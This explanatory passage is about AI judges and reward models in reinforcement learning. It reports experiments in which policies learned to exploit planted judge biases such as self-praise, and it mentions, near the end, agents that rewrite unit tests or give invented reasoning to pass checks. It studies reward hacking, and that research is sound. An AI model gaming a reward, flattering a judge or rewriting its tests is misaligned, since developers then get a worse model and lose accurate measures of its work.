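A judge's bias does harm only if the policy learns to exploit it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases by adding 0.5 to the reward when an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It usually started earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. In the other two settings, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn from the added reward.

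When the model did exploit a bias, its real performance got worse. Ordinary training raised its score on medical questions from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Which problems an AI judge avoids

An AI judge is easier to update when developers change their standards. If they decide that summaries must not add outside facts, they can add that rule to the judge's instructions, and it applies to the next output. A reward model fitted to old comparisons would need new labels that show the difference. An AI judge might also work out that the Reddit post never names the beach, so the weather forecast must be invented.

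This works only for changes that developers notice and can put into words. If users slowly tire of a certain kind of reply, the judge will keep rewarding it until someone updates the instructions.

A general-purpose judge also does not depend on a small set of comparisons from one earlier policy. Its broader training should help it judge unfamiliar outputs, although that training has limits too.

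Written instructions can't define everything, so words such as "clear" and "helpful" keep whatever meaning the judge learned from past text and human feedback. Its factual knowledge also stops at a certain date, so without a way to look things up, it may go on rewarding answers that name a former South African president as the current one. And if human feedback taught it to favour confident, well-written answers, it may accept the same convincing mistakes the raters did.

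The argument that optimization selects errors applies to judges as well as reward models, and the rubric experiments support it. A better judge reduces the problem considerably, and developers can replace a judge without collecting new comparisons. But a more accurate judge does not guarantee a better policy, as the reasoning judges in the creative writing experiment showed.

Automatic checks such as unit tests, which run a program and compare its results with the expected ones, make different mistakes from AI judges. Flattery and good formatting can't make a failing program pass, and fatigue doesn't affect the tests. But they check only the cases someone wrote down. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that checking only the final answer can reward a lucky guess backed by invented reasoning, and that an agent with access to the tests may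 rewrite them. An AI judge that reads the program could catch some of these tricks, while the tests could catch a program that looks right to the judge but does not work. Using both helps most when an output that wrongly passes one is unlikely to pass the other.
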